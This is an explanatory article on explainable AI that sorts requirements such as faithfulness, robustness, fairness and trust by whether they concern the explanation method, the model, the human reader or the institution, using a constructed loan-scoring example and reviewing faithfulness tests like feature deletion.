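# Requirements for AI explanation methods: which concern the algorithm, the human reader, the model or the whole system

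## What explanation methods are and what has been asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of trained machine learning models understandable to people. Most of the work concerns models that nobody can read directly. A deep neural network turns an input into an output using millions of learned numbers, and a loan officer who saw those numbers could not tell from them why the network scored one applicant below another. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that produce something easier to read, such as a ranking of the inputs, a short rule or a sentence of text. Regulators, buyers and other researchers ask that the results be faithful, robust, fair, plausible and transparent, among other things. The list has been growing for more than thirty years, and its terms do not all describe the same thing.

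### Model, method and explanation

The model is the trained system whose behaviour somebody wants to understand. An explanation method is an algorithm that takes the model, and usually one input, and produces an account of what the model does, called the explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses $f$ for the model, $f(x)$ for its prediction on an input $x$, and $e$ for the explanation method. A local explanation, $e(f(x))$, covers a single prediction, and a global one, $e(f)$, covers the model as a whole. The paper's definition also requires an explanation to present the model in terms a human can understand.

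Take a constructed example, a lender's model with three yes/no inputs, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. Input $a$ is a steady income, $b$ is savings, and $c$ is a long history at the same address. The model computes the score

$$f = 4a + 2bc.$$

Suppose a model scores applicants with a simple formula. A steady income always adds 4 points, while savings and a long address history add 2 points together but nothing separately, so an applicant with all three scores 6. A program that switches off each input in turn and records how far the score drops is an explanation method, and the three numbers it prints are an explanation. Anyone can check those numbers against the formula, but with a real network there is usually no independent record of the model's reasoning to check against.

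Papers use different terms for explanation methods and their outputs, which causes confusion. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls the method an "interpretation algorithm" and its output an "interpretation", and keeps "interpretability" for a property of the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" for the process of explaining and "explanans" for its output. A complaint that "the explanation is unstable" may therefore be about an algorithm or about one particular output, depending on the vocabulary.

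Some models need no separate explanation method because a person can read the model itself. Li and colleagues put a limited number of rules, a shallow decision tree and a linear model with few terms in this class. The limits on size matter because, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a long enough rule list or a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

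### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. The score can be positive or negative, and for an image the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. Many attribution methods rest on the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who ran it up. For a model, the features take the place of the players. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives; the Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all orders. As a formula,

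$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the value of the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For the loan applicant, with "no" standing in for an absent feature, income gets 4 and the other two inputs get 1 each.

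Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, and gave a reason to prefer Shapley values to other scores. Among explanations that add feature scores to a base value, only Shapley values meet their three requirements: the total must equal the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present.

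The proof takes $v$ as given, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so defining $v$ requires deciding how to treat absent features. One can replace them with fixed baseline values, or average the model's output over the training examples that agree with the applicant on the features still present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that such choices lead to very different scores, each of them a Shapley value. Using a baseline also requires choosing its value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that moving from zero to the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions.

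A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. It may imitate the whole model, as when an analyst fits a decision tree to a network's outputs, or only the model's behaviour near one input, in which case it is called local. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, the best-known local method. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients also serve as feature attributions, so surrogate models and feature attributions overlap.

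A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Such an explanation doesn't require an account of the model's internals, and there are usually several true counterfactuals for the same decision.

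Concept explanations describe a model's behaviour through ideas that people already have, which need not be among the model's inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. The method then reports the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra score.

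A text explanation is a justification in ordinary language. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on what human players had said, put the strategy into words. He warned that the words could be plausible without describing the strategy faithfully. Large language models now write both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation may still be unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these models generate the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no special access to how they reached the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence that such explanations are informative. Other models used them to predict what a language model would do, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

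### How the lists of requirements grew

Demands on explanations are older than deep learning. In the 1980s and early 1990s they concerned expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules and facts supplied by specialists. Moore and Paris (1991) drew up nine requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, based on studies of how people explain things to each other and on their own experience of building an explanation component.

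| Requirement | What Moore and Paris asked for |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | An accurate reflection of the system's knowledge and reasoning |
| Knowledge from multiple sources | Access to definitions, domain facts, problem-solving knowledge and a record of the run |
| Naturalness | Coherent text that follows human patterns of discourse, over the whole dialogue |
| Responsiveness | Answers to follow-up questions, or a different explanation if the first one fails |
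| Flexibility | More than one strategy for answering the same question |
| Sensitivity | Attention to the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the earlier dialogue |
| Extensibility | Room for new types of question and new strategies |
| Portability | Strategies that work across domains, with a way to add local ones |
| Adaptive capabilities | Automatic learning of new strategies from experience with users |

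Most of the nine requirements are about the conversation with the user or about the software. Only fidelity concerns whether the explanation is true to the system. Moore and Paris secured it by requiring the program to compose its text directly from the knowledge it used to solve the problem, never from sentences a programmer had written in advance. A neural network has no such readable store of knowledge, so somebody has to extract an explanation with a separate algorithm and then test whether it is accurate.

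Twenty-five years later, Lipton reviewed the machine learning literature to find out why people wanted interpretable models. He found five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He thought they all reflected a gap between what a model is trained to optimise, usually accuracy on test data, and what matters once it is in use. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but can write only part of that into an objective function. Lipton also showed that people used terms such as trust loosely. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model without any explanation. If it means feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control, they would look for different evidence.

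*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) briefly defines several of these words and gives them a different role. Fairness means that the system does not discriminate against protected groups, and privacy means that it protects sensitive information in the data. Robustness means that performance holds up when parameters or inputs vary. Causality means that a change in output that the model predicts would also happen in the real system. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat these as properties that an explanation helps people check, especially where nobody has defined them completely. An explanation that reveals discrimination in a lending model has therefore worked well, even though the model has failed the fairness requirement.

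*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) blurred this distinction by listing fairness, privacy, robustness and causality as desiderata for an interpretable model, alongside fidelity, accuracy, usability, scalability and others. Within two years, papers had described fairness as a reason for wanting explanations, as something explanations help to verify, and as a quality an interpretable model should have.

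Later reviews tried to organize the requirements, mostly by narrowing the subject. Nauta and colleagues chose twelve properties of explanation quality and excluded fairness, safety, causality and privacy. They also found that one in three papers introducing a new method offered only hand-picked examples as evidence that it worked. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded studies with human subjects but still found 362 publications proposing ways to measure explanation quality. They merged the measures into 41 groups under seven headings.

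The largest count of proposed properties comes from Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth, who had found nearly 250 in 160 publications, many of them synonyms or overlapping. He presented it at a seminar in spring 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025, *Explainability in Focus*). Speith advised paying more attention to what is being measured, since a study can measure how well people understand an explanation, an output or a model, and these are different results. Agreeing on vocabulary would not be enough by itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways of measuring faithfulness alone and argues that the concept leaves substantive choices open.

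### Why it matters what a requirement is about

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Someone checking explanations for plausibility would have rejected this one, even though the training data accounted for it. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The fix was to change the data and retrain the classifier. Adjusting the explanation method until it returned more sensible words would have hidden the fault.

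Sundararajan and Najmi describe the reverse case. Their function computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. They explain its output when both inputs equal 5. In the data, $x = 5$ and $y = 5$ only occur together, so $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$. The version of the Shapley value that averages over matching data points therefore splits the credit equally, giving each input 11.25. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten inputs received non-zero scores even though the model did not use them. If one of those inputs were a person's sex, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model discriminated and order a new one. Retraining would not fix the problem, because the fault lies in how the method represents absent features. The unused inputs score zero when the method uses a fixed baseline instead.

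A reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell these cases apart. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps that could come from a sound or a flawed model, explained by a sound or a flawed method. A person who judges the heatmaps by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations.

The same difficulty arises before any testing, when someone writes the requirement. Suppose the lender in the constructed example must provide "fair explanations". That could mean that the score should not depend on address history, which counts against people who have recently moved to the country. It could also mean that explanations should be equally accurate for different groups of applicants, or that rejected applicants should be able to appeal. Changing the formula would meet the first demand but would not provide an appeal, which needs staff and a procedure.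 Until the lender knows which of these the requirement means, it cannot fix a failure or decide who should work on it. Li and colleagues sorted a similar mix of terms into five groups by what each term describes.

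## Sorting requirements by what they are about

Li and colleagues isolate one requirement, trustworthiness, which they apply only to explanation methods. A method is trustworthy when it "properly reveals the underlying rationale" behind a model's decisions. The rationale can be any information that helps someone understand the model, such as which input features it relies on or which training examples influenced it most. They included the word "properly" because an explanation method is usually a separate program added to a finished model, and its output may have nothing to do with that model. In one experiment they cite, researchers randomized part of a network's parameters and reran several attribution methods. A few produced the same explanations as before, even though the network had changed a great deal.

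A trustworthy method can explain a bad model. If a lender's model refuses people for a foolish reason, the method should show that reason. The definition also covers only what an explanation includes, so a method that reveals very little can be trustworthy but useless. Li and colleagues concede this, and also that the definition is not mathematically rigorous.

They then went through the other requirements they had found in earlier reviews and separated them by what each describes:

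- Informativeness, plausibility and satisfaction describe whether people can understand the explanation.
- Reliability, robustness, trust, fidelity, faithfulness and transparency describe the algorithm, and are either close to trustworthiness or part of it.
- Causality and transparency depend on the model's underlying rationale.
- Fairness, transferability (whether what the model learned holds in a new setting) and privacy are standards that constrain the model.
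- Accountability and traceability belong to an evaluation of the whole system.

The sorting takes up one sentence of a long survey, with no argument for the individual placements. Transparency appears twice without comment. The distinction between the algorithm and the model is the most useful part, and Li and colleagues illustrate it with two image classifiers explained by the same trustworthy method. One classifier relies on parts of the object it is meant to recognize and the other relies on the background. People will find the second explanation harder to understand because of the classifier it explains, even though the method has done equally well on both.

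### Other published sortings

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) separated the properties of explanation methods from those of single explanations. *Properties of Explanations*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, restates their two lists. The four properties of methods are expressive power (the form the explanations take, such as rules or weighted sums), translucency (how much the method relies on the model's internals), portability (the range of models it works with) and algorithmic complexity (how much computation it needs). The nine properties of single explanations are accuracy, fidelity, consistency, stability, comprehensibility, certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness.

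The distinction is practical because a buyer can check most of the method properties before seeing any explanations. It is less helpful for deciding what to repair. Stability is listed as a property of single explanations, yet the textbook attributes instability to the method, which may be too sensitive to small changes in the input or may sample data at random. Accuracy, meaning how well the explanation itself predicts new data, also depends on the model, since a surrogate that perfectly imitates a poor model will predict poorly.

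The twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues chose, which they call the Co-12, all describe explanations. Six concern the content:

- correctness, or faithfulness to the model
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers
- consistency, which asks that identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity, which asks that similar inputs get similar explanations
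- contrastivity, or whether the explanation shows why this outcome occurred and another did not
- covariate complexity, or how hard the features named in the explanation are to understand

Three properties concern the presentation: compactness, composition (the format) and confidence (whether the explanation includes probabilities). The last three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can interact with the explanation or correct it). Nauta and colleagues insist on evaluating correctness and coherence separately, because an explanation can match everything a person believes and still describe the model incorrectly. They assigned each property to its "most prominent dimension", so a property may have more than one.

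Dembinsky and colleagues reduced the list to seven requirements in their framework, VXAI. Two concern interpretability: parsimony (keeping the explanation short) and plausibility. The other five are technical: coverage (every input gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They leave out fairness because they consider it a matter of the model's behaviour, even though people often use explanations to measure it.

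Their 41 groups of metrics cover these seven requirements very unevenly. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and three more do so in part, while 12 measure plausibility. Coverage and consistency have two each, and efficiency has one. The number of groups is a poor indicator of how well researchers can measure each requirement. A clock is enough to measure computing time, whereas fidelity has many metrics partly because researchers have not agreed on one.

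The metrics need sorting too. The most common one, with 119 sources, compares explanations with answers known in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues list it under both fidelity and plausibility, and warn that when the answers come from human annotators, the score tends to reflect plausibility. A supplier's high score on this metric may therefore show only that its explanations look right to people.

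*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) presents a broader scheme than the others. Its three authors, from computer science and philosophy, sorted requirements into five groups by what each requirement aims to "constrain, regulate, or improve".

| Target | Examples | What meeting the requirement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Fairness, safety | The design or training of the model |
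| Explanation method | Faithfulness, scalability | Whether the technique gives reliable access to the system |
| Explanation | Accessibility, complexity | The content, as something communicated to a reader |
| Human interactions | Trust, satisfaction | The states of the people involved |
| Institution | Accountability, legal compliance | Organizational procedures and social norms |

The scheme also classifies each requirement by its purpose and by how one would justify it. Unlike Li and colleagues' sorting, it separates the explanation from the method and has no group for the model's rationale. The scheme is meant to keep people from mistakenly trying to fix a biased system by redesigning its explanations.

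### Asking what would have to change

The same paper points out that meeting a requirement takes action by a particular part of the system, whether technical, human or institutional. This suggests a procedure for sorting any term, including terms that no published scheme covers:

1. Describe a specific failure of the requirement.
2. Name the change that would remove the failure. Leave alone any part that nobody has faulted, and reject any change that would only hide the failure.
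3. Whatever has to change is the target of the requirement.
4. If different failures of the same requirement call for changes to different things, write a separate requirement for each.

In the constructed lender example, the model computes $f = 4a + 2bc$ from a steady income ($a$), savings ($b$) and a long address history ($c$). If the explanation method reports that address history contributed nothing to the score of an applicant who has all three, the report is false, because savings and address history together added 2 points. The method has to change. Rewriting the formula could also make the report true, but nobody has complained about the formula. If the lender instead decides that address history should not affect the score, the formula has to change. Deleting address history from the printed explanation would only hide the problem.

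The table shows the result of the procedure for every term that Li and colleagues sorted. A dash means that a scheme omits the term or does not place it in a single group. Words in brackets are the scheme's own name for the requirement.

| Term | What would have to change if it failed | Li and colleagues | Co-12 | VXAI | Five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Explanation: include what this reader needs | Human understanding | User (context) | – | – |
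| Plausibility | Method, model or the reader's expectations, depending on whether the explanation is faithful | Human understanding | User (coherence) | Interpretability | – |
| Satisfaction | Human reader: their experience of using the explanation | Human understanding | – | – | Human interactions |
| Reliability | Method: make it work on the inputs where it fails | Algorithm | – | Technical | – |
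| Robustness | Model or method, as two requirements | Algorithm | Content (continuity) | Technical (continuity) | AI system and method, as two entries |
| Trust | Human reader: how far they rely on the system | Algorithm | – | – | Human interactions |
| Fidelity | Method: reproduce the model's outputs more closely | Algorithm | Content (completeness) | Technical | Method (faithfulness) |
| Faithfulness | Method: reflect how the model reached its output | Algorithm | Content (correctness) | Technical (fidelity) | Method |
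| Transparency | Model, method or institution, as separate requirements | Algorithm and model's rationale | – | – | – |
| Causality | Depends on the causal claim | Model's rationale | Out of scope | – | – |
| Fairness | Model: change its inputs, data or training | Constraint on the model | Out of scope | Out of scope | AI system |
| Transferability | Model: retrain it for the new setting | Constraint on the model | – | – | AI system |
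| Privacy | Model: remove the sensitive information it holds | Constraint on the model | Out of scope | – | AI system |
| Accountability | Institution: make someone answerable for decisions | Whole system | – | – | Institution |
| Traceability | Institution: keep records of how each decision came about | Whole system | – | – | Institution (accountability) |

The procedure classifies nine of the fifteen terms the same way Li and colleagues do. The exceptions are informativeness, plausibility, robustness, trust, transparency and causality. Causality has several meanings, so it can't be classified until whoever writes the requirement specifies which causal claim the explanation must support.

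Informativeness is the simplest of the other five. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the heatmap adds nothing about risk factors or what to do next. The radiologist understands the heatmap, so the remedy is an explanation with different content.

Fidelity and faithfulness show why it helps to distinguish a method from its explanations. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec list fidelity as a property of a single explanation because errors appear there. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* assigns it to the method because correcting one explanation by hand would not fix the next. But an editor or page designer can improve an explanation's length and wording without changing the method.

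Some models serve as their own explanation, which Nauta and colleagues write as $e = f$. If the lender shows applicants the formula itself, the explanation must be faithful to the model. If applicants find the formula too complicated, they are objecting to the model, because there is no separate explanation method to repair.

### Robustness of the model and robustness of the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat robustness as a matter of the model's performance, while Li and colleagues use the word for a property of explanation methods. The requirement "the system must be robust" therefore leaves unclear whether to test the model or the explanation method.

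Replacing the word with a synonym doesn't solve the problem. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), some researchers use "sensitivity" and others "robustness" for much the same idea, while "stability" can refer to how much an explanation depends on the method's settings. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues found papers that called the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of models, and kept "consistency" for repeated runs on the same input. In the textbook's version of Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, however, consistency means that different models trained for the same task get similar explanations. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* has separate entries for the robustness of the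 AI system and of the explanation, but lists "consistency" and "continuity" as alternative names for both.

Stating what may vary and what must stay the same is safer. Suppose the lender in the constructed example approves scores of 5 or more. An applicant with a steady income, savings and a long address history scores 6 and gets the loan. If she had recently moved house, she would score 4 and be refused, and her Shapley value for savings would fall from 1 to 0.

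If the lender thinks that nobody should be refused a loan for moving house, it wants a more robust model and has to change the formula. The change in the explanation was correct, because savings add nothing to the score without a long address history. A method that still gave savings a value of 1 after the move would be more stable but wrong. If instead the method relies on random sampling and gives savings 0.7 on one run and 1.3 on the next, with the same formula and the same applicant, the method is at fault.

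With a real network the cause is harder to identify. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) shows two points whose explanations differ, apparently because the classifier itself lacks robustness. According to the paper, stability is too poorly defined to tell whether a difference comes from the explanation method or from normal variation in the data or the model's decision boundary. The paper also notes that a method that returned the same explanation for every input, however wrong, would get a perfect score on a common stability metric. Subhash and colleagues note that explanations tend to vary where the model's function curves sharply, but that some methods produce explanations that vary faster than the function does.

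If similar inputs get the same output but different explanations, that does not prove that the explanation method is at fault. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split sends an input with a value of 2.99 for one feature down one branch and an otherwise identical input with 3.01 down the other. The two branches may use entirely different features, so a faithful method should explain the two inputs differently even if both branches lead to the same answer.

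Researchers disagree about how stable explanations should be. *Properties of Explanations* calls high stability "always desirable", although its definition makes an exception when a small change in the input strongly changes the prediction. *ExSum* says that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) treats instability as a failure or a desired characteristic, depending on its cause. It adds that users may take unstable explanations as proof that the model is unfair and reject the whole system, which would be a mistake if the explanation method caused the instability.

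Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that whether an explanation should be robust depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including noisy pixels that mattered only by accident. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon the model predicts needs to see the aspects the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more robust than the model. Such an explanation leaves out influences that did affect the output. *ExSum* goes further and places robustness under understandability, because erratic explanations make it hard for people to find general patterns. A requirement that explanations be robust should therefore also state what the reader will use them for.

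### Transparency, trust and plausibility

Li and colleagues probably listed transparency twice because a model needs a rationale that people can follow and a method has to reveal that rationale. Applying the procedure gives a third meaning, which is whether the institution shares the explanation. If the constructed lender used a network that nobody could read, it could replace the network with a simpler model. If its model was readable but its explanation method never showed how savings and address history work together, it would need a better method. If both were good but the lender refused to tell applicants anything, it would have to change its policy.

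These remedies are not interchangeable. Publishing every parameter of a network would satisfy a demand for disclosure, but applicants would still not know why they had been refused. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* defines the requirement as having "transparent systems" and gives openness as a synonym, which leaves all three meanings possible. A contract that requires transparency should specify who must be able to find out what.

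Trust is a person's attitude. Li and colleagues' placement of it makes sense if they meant that people should be able to trust the explanations, which is a requirement on the algorithm and is already called trustworthiness. The difference matters because people can trust a bad method or distrust a good one. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people accept predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. A survey that found high trust in a system would therefore be weak evidence that its explanations were accurate. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* asks for appropriate trust, a requirement that can fail because people rely on the system too much or too little.

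The procedure is also limited when a requirement concerns trust, because what has to change is a state of mind, which nobody can adjust directly. The lender could try to influence it by training its loan officers, showing them how often the model has been wrong, or redesigning the screen. A requirement on human readers should therefore state both what should change in the reader and what the organization can alter to bring that about. Otherwise a design team may be held responsible for the loan officers' confidence when it controls only the screen.

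Plausibility is harder to sort because an implausible explanation can have several causes. Suppose a loan officer sees that a long address history raised an applicant's score and objects that it has nothing to do with repaying a loan. The first step is to test whether the explanation is faithful. If it isn't, the method needs repair. If it is, either the model relies on something it should not, or the officer is mistaken and address history does help predict repayment. The published schemes place plausibility with the user or under interpretability, which reasonably describes where people notice the problem but is a poor guide to fixing it. As with the newsgroup classifier, adjusting the method could hide a fault elsewhere, and Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who consider it unethical to optimize explanations so that they hide undesirable features.

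### Whether each requirement can have one target

Moshkovitz and colleagues write that properties such as faithfulness and robustness "are not linked to a single level". Their levels are stages of work: defining a property, evaluating it, and interpreting it when the system is in use. Faithfulness has to go through all three stages but remains a requirement on the explanation method throughout, so their point is compatible with assigning it one target. Their point is also a useful warning that a requirement still needs a definition and a test after its target has been chosen.

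A more serious difficulty is that the five-target scheme, which rates how strongly each requirement relates to each target, shows some relation between fairness and all five. Splitting the requirement resolves much of this. The hypothetical lender's demand for "fair explanations" splits into requirements on the score, the explanations and the appeals procedure. Each can fail while the others hold, so each can have its own target and test. Subhash and colleagues use a separate name, homogeneity, for the requirement that explanations be equally good across groups.

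Splitting does not work for requirements that describe a relation between an explanation and a reader. If loan officers cannot follow an explanation, a shorter one or an hour of training might help, and neither remedy is correct in principle. A similar choice arises between changing the method and changing the model. *ExSum* mentions a model whose designers met a requirement on explanations by training the model specifically to have robust ones. An auditor who has to take the model as given would have to ask for a different method. Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that people differ in what they may change. For example, a developer can change parameters or training data, while an expert in the field where the model is used may have no authority to retrain it. Where several changes would work, the choice depends on cost and on who can act.

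The other objection is that sorting rests on judgement, as *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* acknowledges. Its authors discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, so their table does not show how often people working independently would choose the same target. They say that other valid classifications may exist, and they call for studies in which experts annotate the requirements. Their placement of responsibility, for example, is open to dispute. They assign it to the AI system, and they define requirements on the AI system as ones that call for changes to its design or training. Yet their conditions for responsibility include a human overseer who knows enough to judge the situation and has the power to intervene. Retraining the model would not give anyone that power, so the procedure would assign at least part of the requirement to the institution.

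Asking what would have to change still requires judgement, because the answer depends on which failure one has in mind, but it makes disagreements easier to settle. Two people may argue indefinitely about whether robustness "belongs to" the model. If one of them says that the unstable explanations come from random sampling in the method, they can rerun the method on the same input with the random seed fixed and see whether the explanations still differ.

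## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Rerunning a method with a fixed seed quickly shows whether its output is reproducible. Faithfulness is harder to test because a large network has no independent record of its reasoning. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were accurate. Each test assumes something about how the result relates to the model's reasoning, and can mislead if that assumption is false.

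### Matching the outputs and matching the reasoning

Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness. If the explanation is a surrogate model $g$, an analyst runs it and the original model $f$ on the same $n$ inputs and calculates the share on which they agree:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. For numerical scores, analysts can use the average squared difference instead.

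A surrogate can have 100% fidelity and still misdescribe the model. The hypothetical lender's formula is $f = 4a + 2bc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for income, savings and address history. Suppose everyone in the lender's files has either both savings and a long address history or neither. The surrogate $g = 4a + 2b$ then gives the right score for everyone on file, even though it leaves out address history. If an applicant with a steady income and savings moves house, the model scores her 4 but the surrogate scores her 6, so a lender relying on the surrogate would wrongly tell her that moving made no difference.

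Testing combinations of inputs that do not occur in the files would show that this surrogate is unfaithful. It would not detect a table listing the score for each of the eight possible combinations, which always gives the same score as the formula but only looks it up. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, set out an assumption under which this difference would not matter: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this assumption holds, perfect fidelity on all inputs proves faithfulness. Even without it, a surrogate can be rejected when its output differs from the model's, because it has not captured how the model produced that output.

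A fidelity figure also depends on which inputs the analyst chose. If the lender refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has 90% fidelity. The analyst needs to test a local surrogate, such as LIME's, near the input it explains, because it may be accurate there and wrong about most other applicants.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to assess that would not need the explanation. They can assess whether the explanation is plausible. The worst case may be a judge who believes a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

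For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human annotators' answers as a test of faithfulness. They also reject improvements in users' performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more convincing when the prediction is correct, yet they would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

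Jacovi and Goldberg's other main argument is against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method, and by 2020 they had done so for many. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive and compared a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn. They proposed grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They left the challenge of developing a scale to other researchers.

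*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on sets of models that predict about equally well, and found that faithfulness results can vary widely. On California housing data, both methods failed a pass/fail faithfulness check in 6% of cases. On wine-quality data, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%. Scores on a version of the check based on rank correlation, where random scores would get about zero, fell from 0.63 to 0.29 for SHAP and from 0.71 to 0.31 for LIME. The claim "SHAP is faithful" is therefore too vague to be useful, and a requirement needs to specify the model, the data and the acceptable failure rate.

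### Deleting and restoring features

The most direct test of a feature attribution is to remove the features with the highest scores and see what happens to the output.

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value that stands for its absence, and record the model's output.
3. Do the same with the next feature, keeping the earlier ones deleted, until none are left.
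4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve. If the ranking is accurate, the output should fall early.

An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the top features first, so the output should recover early if the explanation is faithful. For a selected set of words or features, comprehensiveness is the drop in output after deleting the set, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score.

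For a loan applicant with all three inputs, deleting the inputs one after another, income first, lowers the loan score from 6 to 2, then to 0, where it stays. The Shapley values are 4, 1 and 1, while switching off each input on its own gives single-deletion scores of 4, 2 and 2. Both explanations put income first and tie the other two inputs, so they produce the same deletion curve, and the curve cannot show which is better. Correlating each explanation's scores with the drops in the loan score does not help either. The Faithfulness Estimate, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies to tabular classifiers, measures this correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. With single deletions, both explanations get a perfect 1, because the correlation is the same whether the two tied inputs score 1 each or 2 each.

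Deletion tests assume that each feature contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it, and it is false for the lender's model. After savings are deleted, deleting address history changes nothing, although the formula treats the two inputs identically. The opposite problem arises if a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so deleting them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

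The tests also assume that if the output falls when part of an input is removed, that part mattered to the model. But a photograph with a grey hole in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason instead.

Deletion can also penalize a correct explanation. In *The Directed Prediction Change* (2025), Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues evaluated 4,744 explanations of models trained on credit records and skin-lesion images. Some of the models were linear. A linear model's gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) is its list of weights, so it is known to be correct, but the deletion test rated it about the same as random scores. The gradient describes what happens when a feature increases slightly, whereas deletion moves the feature to its baseline, which may be higher, lower or the same. Deleting a feature already at its baseline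 changes nothing, whatever the feature's weight.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. It describes the change from the baseline, and the deletion test rates it as optimal on linear models. Iselborn and colleagues adapted the test to gradients by reversing the sign of a change in output whenever the attribution and the perturbation point in opposite directions. Before rejecting a method for a poor deletion score, an evaluator should check that the method's attributions are meant to describe the effect of deletion.

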